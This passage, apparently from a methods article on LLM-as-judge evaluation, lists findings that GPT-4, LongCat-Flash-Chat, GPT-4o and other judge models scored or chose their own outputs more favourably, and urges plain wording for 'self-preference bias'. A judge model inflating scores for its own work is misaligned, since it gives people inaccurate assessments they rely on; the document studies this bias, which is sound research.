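| Pride | GPT-4 scored its translations 8.1 points above a human rater's scores at first, and 14.6 points above them after ten rewrites. |
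| Machiavellian judge | LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of close pairs, compared with 43.4% for designated answers by other models. |
| Blindly biased judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of close pairs, compared with 42.2%. |
| Self-love | GPT-4o paired pleasant words mostly with whichever model the prompt told it that it was. |
| Ego | Chae and colleagues' judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own selection and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's, whichever model had really chosen the set. |

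These sentences would be true whatever the cause. "Self-preference bias" is harder to replace because it is the standard term. Authors who use it can prevent most misunderstandings by saying what they compared the judge's scores with and whether the judge was told who wrote the text.
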